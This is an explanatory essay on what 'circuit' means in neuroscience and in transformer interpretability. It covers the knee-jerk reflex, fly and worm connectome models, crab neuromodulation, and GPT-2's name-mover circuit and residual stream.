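# Synaptic wiring and the residual stream: what "circuit" means in brains and in transformers

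## What "circuit" means in neuroscience and in transformer research

In neuroscience, a circuit is a set of neurons whose connections let them do a job together, such as producing a reflex. In research on artificial neural networks, a circuit is a selected part of a model's computation that accounts for one thing the model does, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The second use grew out of the first, and both kinds of circuit are drawn as nodes connected by arrows. But the arrows represent different things, and in the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, it is not obvious what they represent.

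### Neurons, synapses and two views of the brain

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells, combines them, and sends electrical pulses down a fibre called the axon. The axon ends at junctions with other cells, called synapses. A pulse arriving at a typical synapse releases a chemical that either excites the receiving cell, making it more likely to fire, or inhibits it, making it less likely to fire. Each synaptic connection therefore has a sender, a receiver, a sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and a strength, which varies widely between synapses. Describing a circuit in the traditional sense means saying which neurons are in it and which of them make synapses onto which.

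David Barack and John Krakauer call this tradition the Sherringtonian view, after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who explained reflexes in these terms. They define it as explaining cognition by the signals that neurons, as nodes in a network, transform and pass to one another through specific point-to-point connections. A Sherringtonian account can include biological detail, down to the chemical that a given cell releases, or it can leave out the biology and keep only nodes with weighted connections. In both cases, the explanation depends on which nodes connect to which.

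Research on how monkeys judge motion provides an example of such an account. A monkey watches dots, some drifting in the same direction and the rest moving at random, and reports that direction by moving its eyes. Neurons in visual area MT fire according to the direction and strength of the motion. They project to neurons in area LIP, which sum the evidence over time, and the eyes move when the sum for one direction reaches a threshold. Later findings have cast doubt on parts of this account, but it is still a good example because it assigns each step to particular cells and explains the links between steps as projections from some cells to others.

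The rival Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the joint activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space of possible states. It explains cognition by movement within such spaces and transformations between them. On this view, the wiring matters only indirectly, because it helps explain why the activity moves as it does.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the distinction between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views to AI models. It reports that the Hopfieldian view has displaced the Sherringtonian one in much of neuroscience. It is therefore slightly odd that AI researchers borrowed "circuit" from the Sherringtonian view, which had been losing influence. Some AI researchers also draw on the Hopfieldian view in representation engineering, a technique for reading and adjusting a model's overall internal state.

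### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text and scores every possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next token is "Mary".

The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This is the token's embedding. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice: first come the outputs of its attention heads, then the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out the resulting sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability,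 the field that tries to work out what goes on inside such networks. In simplified notation, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and m_k is what its MLP adds. Each a_k depends on the stream as it stood at the end of the previous layer, and each m_k on the stream with a_k already in it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a given input comes close to reweighting the contributions.)

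An attention head moves information from one token position to another. The head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. A final matrix maps the mixture back to the size of the stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. In the example, a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" at the final "to" can bring the name to the position where the model predicts the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer's attention output is the sum of their outputs.

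An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts each number through a nonlinear function (a simple version sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are called the MLP's neurons because each is computed from a weighted sum of inputs, roughly as a biological neuron responds to its combined inputs.

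Heads and MLPs are the model's components. Researchers say a component "reads from" the stream when it takes its input there and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences.

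A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the property, and that changing this activity should change the model's behaviour to match. A direction that meets both conditions may still be only one of several ways the model represents the same property.

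Researchers need features because a single neuron often doesn't represent a single thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make it especially hard to draw a wiring diagram. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can consider one by one.

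### A circuit as part of a graph

A transformer's computational graph has a node for each component and an arrow from one node to another wherever the output of the first can contribute to the second. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph, a small selection of these nodes and arrows, that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test this by checking that the behaviour suffers when they remove the circuit, and that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model.

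Some researchers use single MLP neurons or features as nodes instead of whole components, which greatly changes the size of the graph. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are MLP neurons.

For the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. One group of heads, active at the second "John", detects that the name has occurred before. A second group brings this signal to the final position, where it reduces the attention that a third group, the name movers, gives to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Smaller groups do related work, and a few heads make the right answer less likely. The evidence for the links comes mainly from path patching, which changes what one component sends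 to another. The explanation is Sherringtonian in that it identifies the parts, gives each a job, and describes how results pass from one to the next, much like the account of the monkey's eye movements.

### From image recognition to language

The word "circuit" came into transformer research through work on image recognition. Olah and colleagues proposed to study InceptionV1 in the spirit of neuroscience and cell biology, neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They claimed that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, though they called this claim speculative. Their glossary defines an edge as a link between two nodes in adjacent layers, with a weight equal to the weight between those nodes in the network.

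Olah and colleagues give the example of curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved line at a particular angle and get their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors. The connection from an early detector to a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When both detectors prefer the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid trace out the shape of the curve. Early detectors for the opposite angle connect through negative weights. Olah and colleagues use physiologists' terms for these connections, calling positive weights excitatory and negative weights inhibitory. To test their understanding, they rebuilt the circuit with all the weights set by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

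An edge of this sort resembles a synapse in form because it joins two particular units and has a sign and a strength. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) thought that researchers who study artificial networks even have an advantage over neuroscientists. A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, shows only which weights are non-zero, while the values of the weights in an artificial network can be read directly.

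The fit was imperfect even in image networks, because some edges had to be calculated and the calculation could be wrong. InceptionV1 passes some of its signals through narrow intermediate layers. Olah and colleagues calculated the weights between neurons on either side of these layers by multiplying two sets of weights together and ignoring a nonlinear step in between. Voss and colleagues give a case where such multiplication misleads. Certain neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail, whichever side the fine detail is on. An earlier neuron that responds to fine detail therefore excites the boundary detector in some pictures and inhibits it in others, by different routes. The two routes cancel in the multiplied weights, so the calculated connection is near zero although the influence is real.

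Elhage, Nanda, Olah and colleagues (2021) extended the programme to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wrote that transformers call for reverse engineering "in a pretty different way", partly because attention heads have no counterpart in a network like InceptionV1. The residual stream is another difference. Components only add to it and take linear readings from it, so one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect the individual numbers in the stream to be meaningful units. Components also have no weights directly connecting them to each other, so Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weights one component uses to write to the stream by the weights another uses to read from it. They call the results virtual weights.

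"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs. It calls its lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness, since they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The paper also introduced a narrower sense of "circuit" that researchers still use. Within a single attention head, the "QK circuit" determines where the head attends, and the "OV circuit" determines what it copies from there.

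The nodes of a circuit also changed. Wang and colleagues note that their definition of a circuit is coarser than that of Olah and colleagues, because its nodes are components rather than features. Researchers now use both kinds of node. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that looks for a minimal set of heads and MLPs sufficient for a capability across a whole dataset, and another that traces how features lead to the model's decision on a single input. Researchers have also continued to link the field to brain science. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the field's leaders have sometimes called it the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks".

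Edges are the part of the circuit concept that has changed most from its origin in neuroscience. Most pairs of neurons in a brain do not share a synapse. Two features in InceptionV1 have an edge only if their layers are adjacent. In a transformer, components add their outputs to a shared residual stream, so, as Li and Subramani note, any component can influence any component downstream of it, however many layers lie between them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Counting every pair in which one comes early enough to feed the other gives 11,298 edges. The architecture provides all of them before training starts, so anyone who draws a circuit with a few dozen arrows needs some further test for which arrows to keep.

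## How synaptic connections define a circuit

Most pairs of neurons share no synapse, so finding one between two neurons is informative. The knee-jerk reflex is a useful example because it needs only three kinds of neuron and a doctor can trigger it with a rubber hammer.

### The knee-jerk reflex, cell by cell

The hammer hits the tendon below the kneecap and pulls on the quadriceps, the muscle at the front of the thigh that straightens the knee. The pull stretches small sensors inside the muscle, called muscle spindles, and the sensory neurons attached to them fire. The axons of these neurons run into the spinal cord, where they branch.

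Some branches make excitatory synapses directly onto the motor neurons of the quadriceps. A motor neuron has its cell body in the spinal cord and an axon that ends on muscle fibres. When enough of the sensory neurons fire together, the motor neurons fire too, the quadriceps contracts, and the lower leg kicks forward.

The kick would meet resistance if the hamstrings, the muscles at the back of the thigh that bend the knee, contracted at the same time. Other branches of the same sensory axons prevent this by exciting inhibitory interneurons (interneurons link other neurons to each other). These synapse onto the hamstring motor neurons and make them less likely to fire, so the hamstrings relax. Physiologists call this reciprocal inhibition. The interneurons are necessary because the sensory neurons excite every neuron they synapse onto, so they can't inhibit the motor neurons directly.

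| Sender | Receiver | Sign | Effect of the hammer tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory neuron from the quadriceps | Quadriceps motor neuron | Excitatory | Quadriceps contracts |
| Sensory neuron from the quadriceps | Inhibitory interneuron | Excitatory | Interneuron fires |
| Inhibitory interneuron | Hamstring motor neuron | Inhibitory | Hamstrings relax |

Each row is a claim about one connection. A full account would add a column for strength, because a pulse from one sensory neuron changes a motor neuron's voltage only slightly, and the reflex depends on many pulses arriving together. The claims can be tested. For example, if the interneurons were silenced, the leg should still kick, but the tap should no longer relax the hamstrings.

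Missing connections also matter. The sensory neuron has no synapse onto the hamstring motor neurons, so it can affect them only through another cell. Any such effect should disappear when that cell stops working.

A missing synapse does not rule out influence altogether, though. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* cites studies that found short paths between almost any two neurons in a fruit fly's brain, so nearly every neuron could in principle reach every other through a few intermediaries. In the paper's own model of the brain's activity, however, the neurons fall into small groups, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If this holds in real flies, which nobody has yet established by stimulating the neurons, most of those indirect paths carry very little. (Chemical signals that travel without synapses are another matter, and a wiring table omits them.)

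### Sherrington's final common path

Sherrington regarded the isolated reflex as a convenient abstraction, since every part of the nervous system connects to the rest. In 1906 he described a sensory neuron as a private path, because it carries only the impulses that start at its own receptor. Every reflex that moves a given muscle has to act through that muscle's motor neurons, so he described these as public and called them the final common path. He cited counts of three times as many sensory fibres entering the human spinal cord as motor fibres leaving it.

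Much of Sherrington's evidence came from dogs whose spinal cord he had separated from the brain. When he stimulated the skin of such a dog's shoulder, the hind leg on the same side scratched, with the muscle that flexes the hip contracting about four times a second. To find out whether two spots on the shoulder acted through the same motor neurons, he stimulated both, timing the stimuli at the second spot to fall between those at the first. If each spot had its own motor neurons, the muscle should have shown two interleaved rhythms, since it can follow a rhythm much faster than four beats a second. But the rhythm stayed the same and the individual contractions often grew larger, which showed that both spots were driving the same motor neurons.

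Two scratch reflexes can reinforce each other in this way because they use the muscle to the same effect. Other reflexes use it for conflicting movements. A harmful stimulus to the foot, for example, makes the leg flex and stay flexed, which uses the same hip muscle. When Sherrington applied such a stimulus during scratching, the scratching stopped, even though he kept stimulating the shoulder. It resumed when he stopped stimulating the foot. The leg did not combine the two movements, and he pointed out that a simple sum of the two influences would have served neither purpose. He suspected that the interference took place at the synapses but could not show it.

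Modern wiring maps show the same kind of convergence. *Convergence of monosynaptic and polysynaptic sensory paths onto common motor outputs* (Miroschnikow, Schlegel and colleagues, 2018) describes it in the fruit fly's feeding system, where some sensory paths reach shared motor outputs through one synapse and others through several.

Brains have shared lines, as transformers do. Sherrington's circuits included them from the beginning, since different reflexes could use the same motor neuron. But a motor neuron is shared in a more limited way than a residual stream. A reflex can use it only if some neuron in the reflex has a synapse onto it, and its output goes only to the cells on which its axon ends. It sends a single train of pulses, so the muscle's response can't depend on which reflex produced them. Every later component can read the residual stream, and two components can add to it in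 different directions, so a later component can respond to one contribution and largely not to the other.

### How researchers map every synapse

A connectome extends the table for the knee jerk to all the neurons in a piece of tissue. Researchers preserve the tissue, image it in very thin layers with an electron microscope, and align the images into a 3D volume. Software traces each neuron from layer to layer and locates the synapses, and people correct the tracing. The result is a list of pairs of neurons, with the number of synapses from the first neuron in each pair to the second.

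The first connectome of a whole animal, published in 1986, mapped the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 5,000 chemical synapses. The FlyWire collaboration's map of the adult fruit fly brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, according to Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Maps of mammalian brains are still partial. The largest in wide use, MICrONS, covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and contains roughly half a billion synapses. It combines wiring with recorded activity for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*.

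Synaptic wiring is selective. The fly's 125,000 neurons can be paired as sender and receiver in over 15 billion ways. Even if each of the 50 million synapses joined a different pair, only about one pair in 300 would be directly connected.

The list of connected pairs leaves out much of what the knee-jerk account needs. It shows which neurons connect, and the number of synapses is a rough guide to strength, so it contains more than the set of non-zero weights that Voss and colleagues had in mind. To determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiver, researchers need evidence about which chemical the sender releases and how the receiver responds to it. The images do not show how far one synapse shifts the receiver's voltage, how easily the receiver fires, or how quickly it reacts. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much they can predict without this information. Two fly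 models published in 2024 tested this.

### A test on motion vision

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. Two model neurons have a connection only if the corresponding real neurons do, and the weight of that connection is

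weight = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The signs come from data on which transmitters and receptors each cell type makes. The strength of one synapse is unknown, so the researchers assumed it is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Each cell type also has an unknown resting voltage and reaction speed. That leaves 734 unknown values, compared with over a million in a model without a connectome.

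To find these values, the researchers trained the network to estimate motion in film clips, using standard methods for training AI models. They used no recordings from real neurons in the training. A small second network turned the model neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so the model neurons had to detect the motion. The researchers repeated the training 50 times and compared the results with measurements from 26 published studies.

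Some cells in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters have established the preference of 32 cell types. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32, and the best-performing single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and that the cells that provide their input have no motion preference.

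Lappalainen and colleagues then tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them. With the full connectome but random values for the 734 unknowns, the models still predicted the bright and dark preferences well, but did poorly on direction of motion. Trained models made poor predictions when the connectome recorded only which cell types connect, not which individual cells. Models given the connections between individual cells but not the number of synapses could predict that a cell was selective for direction, but not which direction it preferred. So the models needed both detailed wiring and a correct assumption about what the circuit is for.

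Even together, the wiring diagram and the training task did not always determine how a cell in the model would respond. In real flies, T4c, a subtype of T4, responds to upward motion. Among the 50 trained models, T4c cells preferred upward motion in one cluster, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The clusters' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the correct cluster did best, but only slightly. The difference between up and down came from two cell types that inhibit T4, called Mi4 and Mi9. In the upward models, Mi4 responded to brightening and Mi9 to dimming, as in real flies. In the downward models, these responses were swapped. Measuring the real T4c cell is enough to choose between the upward and downward models, and the chosen models also correctly predict how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

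The paper describes a further simulation that examined why the approach works as well as it does. The researchers made artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treated each one as a brain with a known connectome, and tried to recover its activity by training a copy with the same connections but unknown strengths. The median correlation between the activity of neurons in the copy and in the original was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Each missing connection leaves one fewer strength to estimate, so a sparse diagram restricts the possible mechanisms far more than a dense one. When the researchers also supplied noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

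### A test on feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. They modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map, did no training at all, and gave every neuron the same properties. Each model neuron i has a voltage v_i that drifts back to a resting value and an input g_i that fades within milliseconds:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − v_rest)) / T

When another neuron j fires, g_i jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses from j to i, up if j is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. When v_i reaches a threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. T sets how fast the voltage changes. The researchers took the electrical constants from earlier work on flies, leaving one free parameter for the whole brain, the effect of a single synapse.

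They first switched on the neurons that detect sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 fired in 1 of 100 simulations.

The main test covered 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region. For each type, the researchers activated the cells in the model to see whether MN9 fired, and used light to activate the same cells in living flies to see whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them did move the proboscis. Of the other 95, 4 moved it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but most cell types do not move the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time. Without this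 screen it was right 84% of the time, which is the fairer figure.

Some of the individual predictions are more persuasive than the totals. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9. When the researchers activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to weak sugar.

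A synapse does not guarantee that the sender can drive the receiver, because other routes through the network may cancel its effect. In the grooming test, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, synapse directly onto aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. JO-CE has 103 synapses onto it and JO-F has 78. Only JO-CE excited aBN1 strongly, both in the model and in recordings from flies, although the table of connections alone would lead a reader to expect both to excite it. The reason may be that JO-F also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three neurons in the simulation let JO-F activate aBN1, but nobody has yet tried this in a fly.

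The model's failures were mostly predictable. Its neurons are silent until excited, so inhibiting one that is already silent has no effect. Real neurons are often active at rest, so inhibition can quiet them even when nothing else is exciting them. This difference probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that may depend on slower chemical messengers that the model leaves out.

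Even with every synapse mapped, where the feeding circuit ends depends partly on the test of function used to define it. In the model, weak stimulation of the sugar neurons activated 45 neurons, and strong stimulation activated 455. Of the most responsive, 47 could make MN9 fire when stimulated alone, and only 14 of those also reduced its firing by at least 20% when silenced. Any of these sets could be called "the feeding circuit". *ApproxBrain* (2026) argues that a wiring diagram shows which connections exist but not which are sufficient for a function, and proposes searching a simulated connectome for all the sufficient sets instead of choosing one.

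### How much the wiring leaves undetermined

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the missing cell properties using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a teacher network stood in for a brain, and a student network had exactly the same connections. The student was not given the teacher's cell properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers had real fly wiring, one from the larva's movement system and one from the adult's sense of direction.

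*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, their preprint on the same theory, reports that a connectome often does not determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task. That matches the three kinds of T4c cell. But when the connectome was known, recording a small number of neurons was enough to infer the activity of the others well above chance. Without the connectome, the inference failed. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many neurons it had.

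In the preprint *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) compared a simulation of the larval fly's brain with rewired versions that preserved the number and strength of neurons' connections. The exact wiring hardly affected the overall size and shape of the response, but it did affect where a given input ended up. This fits the sugar experiment, which depended on a signal getting from particular taste neurons to one particular motor neuron.

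Comparisons between real and shuffled wiring can unfairly favour the real wiring. Because the cell properties are unknown, modellers often adjust them until the real wiring works, then apply the same settings to the shuffled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, another preprint, measured this effect in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate odours with reward or punishment. The model learns 60 odours in sequence and is scored on how accurately it remembers them. Liu shuffled the output connections of the neurons that respond to odours. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher than the shuffled wiring when both used settings chosen for the real one, and also when Liu tuned each version separately. But when Liu tuned each separately and allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

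The result depended on one unmeasured quantity, the proportion of active neurons that belong to a particular subtype. Published imaging suggests about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring fails to learn at all. Liu reasonably attributes this failure to the model rather than the fly. In all three comparisons, however, the model learned better when reward and punishment signals reached separate sets of output neurons, as they largely do in the real wiring, than when the connections mixed them.

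## Brain signals that do not follow the synaptic wiring

Shiu and colleagues' fly model missed one cell type, possibly because it left out slower chemical messengers. Many of these messengers are neuromodulators, chemical signals that change how neurons and synapses behave and often reach cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. A neuromodulator can strengthen a synapse, or make a neuron that normally follows its inputs produce its own rhythm, without changing the wiring diagram.

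### One set of connections, several rhythms

Much of what biologists know about signals that do not follow the synaptic wiring comes from about 30 neurons that control a crab's stomach. They sit in a cluster called the stomatogastric ganglion, which Eve Marder and other physiologists have studied for decades. The ganglion is a good place to test how much wiring explains because little of its wiring is in doubt. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz, 2024) reports that researchers have identified all the neurons in its two feeding networks and their transmitters, and have mapped their connections under several chemical conditions. The ganglion also keeps working in a dish.

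The stomatogastric ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food, repeats about once a second and normally runs continuously. The gastric mill rhythm, which chews food, takes about ten seconds per cycle and starts only when sensory or modulatory neurons trigger it. Many of the motor neurons can fire in time with either rhythm, or with both at once, so the two circuits share neurons.

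*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) describes two ways neuromodulators reach the ganglion. Some arrive in the blood, and others come from projection neurons, whose cell bodies lie elsewhere and whose axons run into the ganglion. When Gnanabharathi and colleagues cut the nerves that carry modulatory signals to the ganglion, the pyloric rhythm disappeared in 7 of 19 preparations. In those seven, the connections among the ganglion's own neurons were still there but were not enough to keep the rhythm going.

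Fahoum and Blitz (2021), in *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity*, studied how a neuron called LPG joins a second rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm. LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, connect it to the neurons that set the pyloric pace. They stimulated a projection neuron called MCN5 at 30 pulses a second. The share of LPG's activity timed to the gastric mill rhythm rose from 0.3% before stimulation to an average of 31% during it, across 11 preparations. LPG kept its fast pyloric bursts and added slow ones, each lasting several pyloric cycles.

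MCN5 releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that neurons use as a signal. Bathing the ganglion in this peptide raised LPG's gastric mill activity only to about 10%, much less than stimulating MCN5 did. The difference came from another neuron, LP, which inhibits LPG. MCN5 also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP in this ganglion, while the peptide bath excited LP, which increased LP's inhibition of LPG. Silencing LP during the bath raised LPG's gastric mill activity to 28%, close to the effect of stimulating MCN5. Killing LP with a light-activated dye had about the same effect.

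They then tested whether the gastric mill neurons were driving LPG's slow bursts through synapses by silencing the pyloric pacemakers and the gastric mill neurons in turn. LPG's fast bursts depended on rhythmic electrical input from the pacemakers, as expected, but its slow bursts needed no synaptic input from either network. The peptide had changed LPG's own electrical properties so that it could produce the slow rhythm by itself. Tracing the connections into LPG on a wiring diagram therefore would not explain its slow bursts.

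The wiring still matters once LPG has switched. Gnanabharathi and colleagues found that the pyloric rhythm sped up during LPG's slow bursts, and that this stopped when they killed LPG. LPG probably affects the rhythm through its electrical synapse with the pacemakers. The rhythm also slowed when a gastric mill neuron called IC fired, but not after they had killed LPG, probably because IC acts on the pacemakers by inhibiting LPG. So the peptide gave LPG a new rhythm, and ordinary connections spread its effects. *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) argues that researchers need to know about neuromodulation and the dynamics of individual neurons as well as connectivity, and that this probably holds across animals, since the vertebrate retina shares these features. For the crab, a table like the one for the knee jerk would need a different version for each chemical state.

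### How a neuropeptide finds its targets

A transmitter released at a synapse acts mainly on the cell across the gap. Neurons release most neuropeptides away from synapses, from packets called dense-core vesicles, and the molecules diffuse through the fluid between cells. They can travel micrometres, much farther than the width of a synaptic gap. The releasing neuron's position affects which cells the peptide reaches, but a cell responds only if it has a matching receptor, which depends on which of its genes are active. The response depends on both the receptor and the cell.

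Despite its tiny nervous system, the worm *C. elegans* makes over 300 neuropeptides and has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, about as many as humans have. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) worked out which neurons could signal to which through neuropeptides. They started from a laboratory screen that had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor and found 461 that work. They kept those that work at low concentrations, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then checked which neurons have each gene switched on. They drew a link from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes the matching receptor, and the two are close enough.

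It wasn't obvious how close two neurons must be for a peptide to carry a signal between them, so the researchers compared four assumptions, from no distance limit to signalling only between neurons that touch. Requiring touch turned out to be too strict, because of 23 receptors that each have a single matching peptide, 21 appeared in at least one neuron that touches no source of that peptide. For instance, the ASG neurons are the only source of the peptide CAPA-1, and their axons run in one of the four layers of the nerve ring, the worm's main bundle of nerve fibres, but neurons in all four layers have the receptor. This reasoning assumes that a receptor works in every cell that makes it, which is plausible but hard to check cell by cell. The main analysis used two intermediate limits, one linking neurons only if they have fibres in the same bundle and the other only if they have fibres in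 the same region of the body.

Even under the stricter of these limits, 34% of all possible links exist, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Under the looser limit, 44% exist. An earlier paper, *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016), mapped signalling in the worm by monoamines, a family of modulators that includes dopamine and serotonin, and found a star-like network in which a few neurons broadcast to many. In the peptide network, by contrast, more than half the neurons belong to a densely connected core.

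In the worm, 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a peptide link and a chemical synapse. These pairs make up only about 5% of the peptide links under the stricter limit, so most peptide links join neurons with no chemical synapse between them. But they make up about two thirds of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptic connections, so neurons that share a synapse can usually signal by peptide as well. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses at all, yet a worm dies without them. A synaptic map shows almost nothing about how they communicate with the rest of the nervous system, while the peptide map links them to it in both directions.

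These links are inferred from genes, chemistry and anatomy. A link means that a signal is possible, but the sender may not release the peptide under ordinary conditions, or too little of it may arrive to have an effect.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A more direct approach is to activate a neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. They engineered worms in which a focused pulse of light activates a single neuron. Every neuron also contains a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when the neuron's calcium level rises, which is a sign of activity. They recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, stimulating one neuron every 30 seconds.

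In this way they tested 23,433 pairs, counting each direction separately, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many of the remaining pairs also failed an equally strict test for the absence of a response, so the other 94% can't all be counted as unconnected. A response doesn't imply a direct link either, because the signal could have passed through other neurons. The atlas therefore measures effective connectivity, which is the causal influence, direct or indirect, that one part has on another under given conditions.

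The 6% is far below the 34% of possible links in the peptide map, but the two figures measure different things. Many peptides slowly make a cell more or less excitable, and that effect may not appear as a burst of calcium within 30 seconds.

The atlas partly matches the wiring. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed the test for having no response. Randi and colleagues made a fairer comparison with anatomy by simulating the whole network, so that the predictions included indirect routes. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and estimated its sign from gene expression. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but the fit across all pairs was poor. Its R², which would be 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero,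 so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

Missing peptides might not be the only reason for the mismatch, because the simulation might also have had the wrong connection strengths or signs. For example, the sensory neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without adding any connections absent from the connectome. The match improved but remained poor. Wrong strengths and signs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, though the simulation's other assumptions, such as how quickly neurons respond, could still contribute to it.

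The researchers then tested 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. These worms had proportionally fewer reliable responses than normal worms, and their responses matched the anatomy better, though still not well. Peptides and other signals from these vesicles therefore explain some of the mismatch, but it isn't clear how much.

The evidence is stronger for particular neurons. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest synaptic routes from RID to the neurons tested take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four worms whose wiring has been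 mapped. Such routes seem unlikely to explain the responses.

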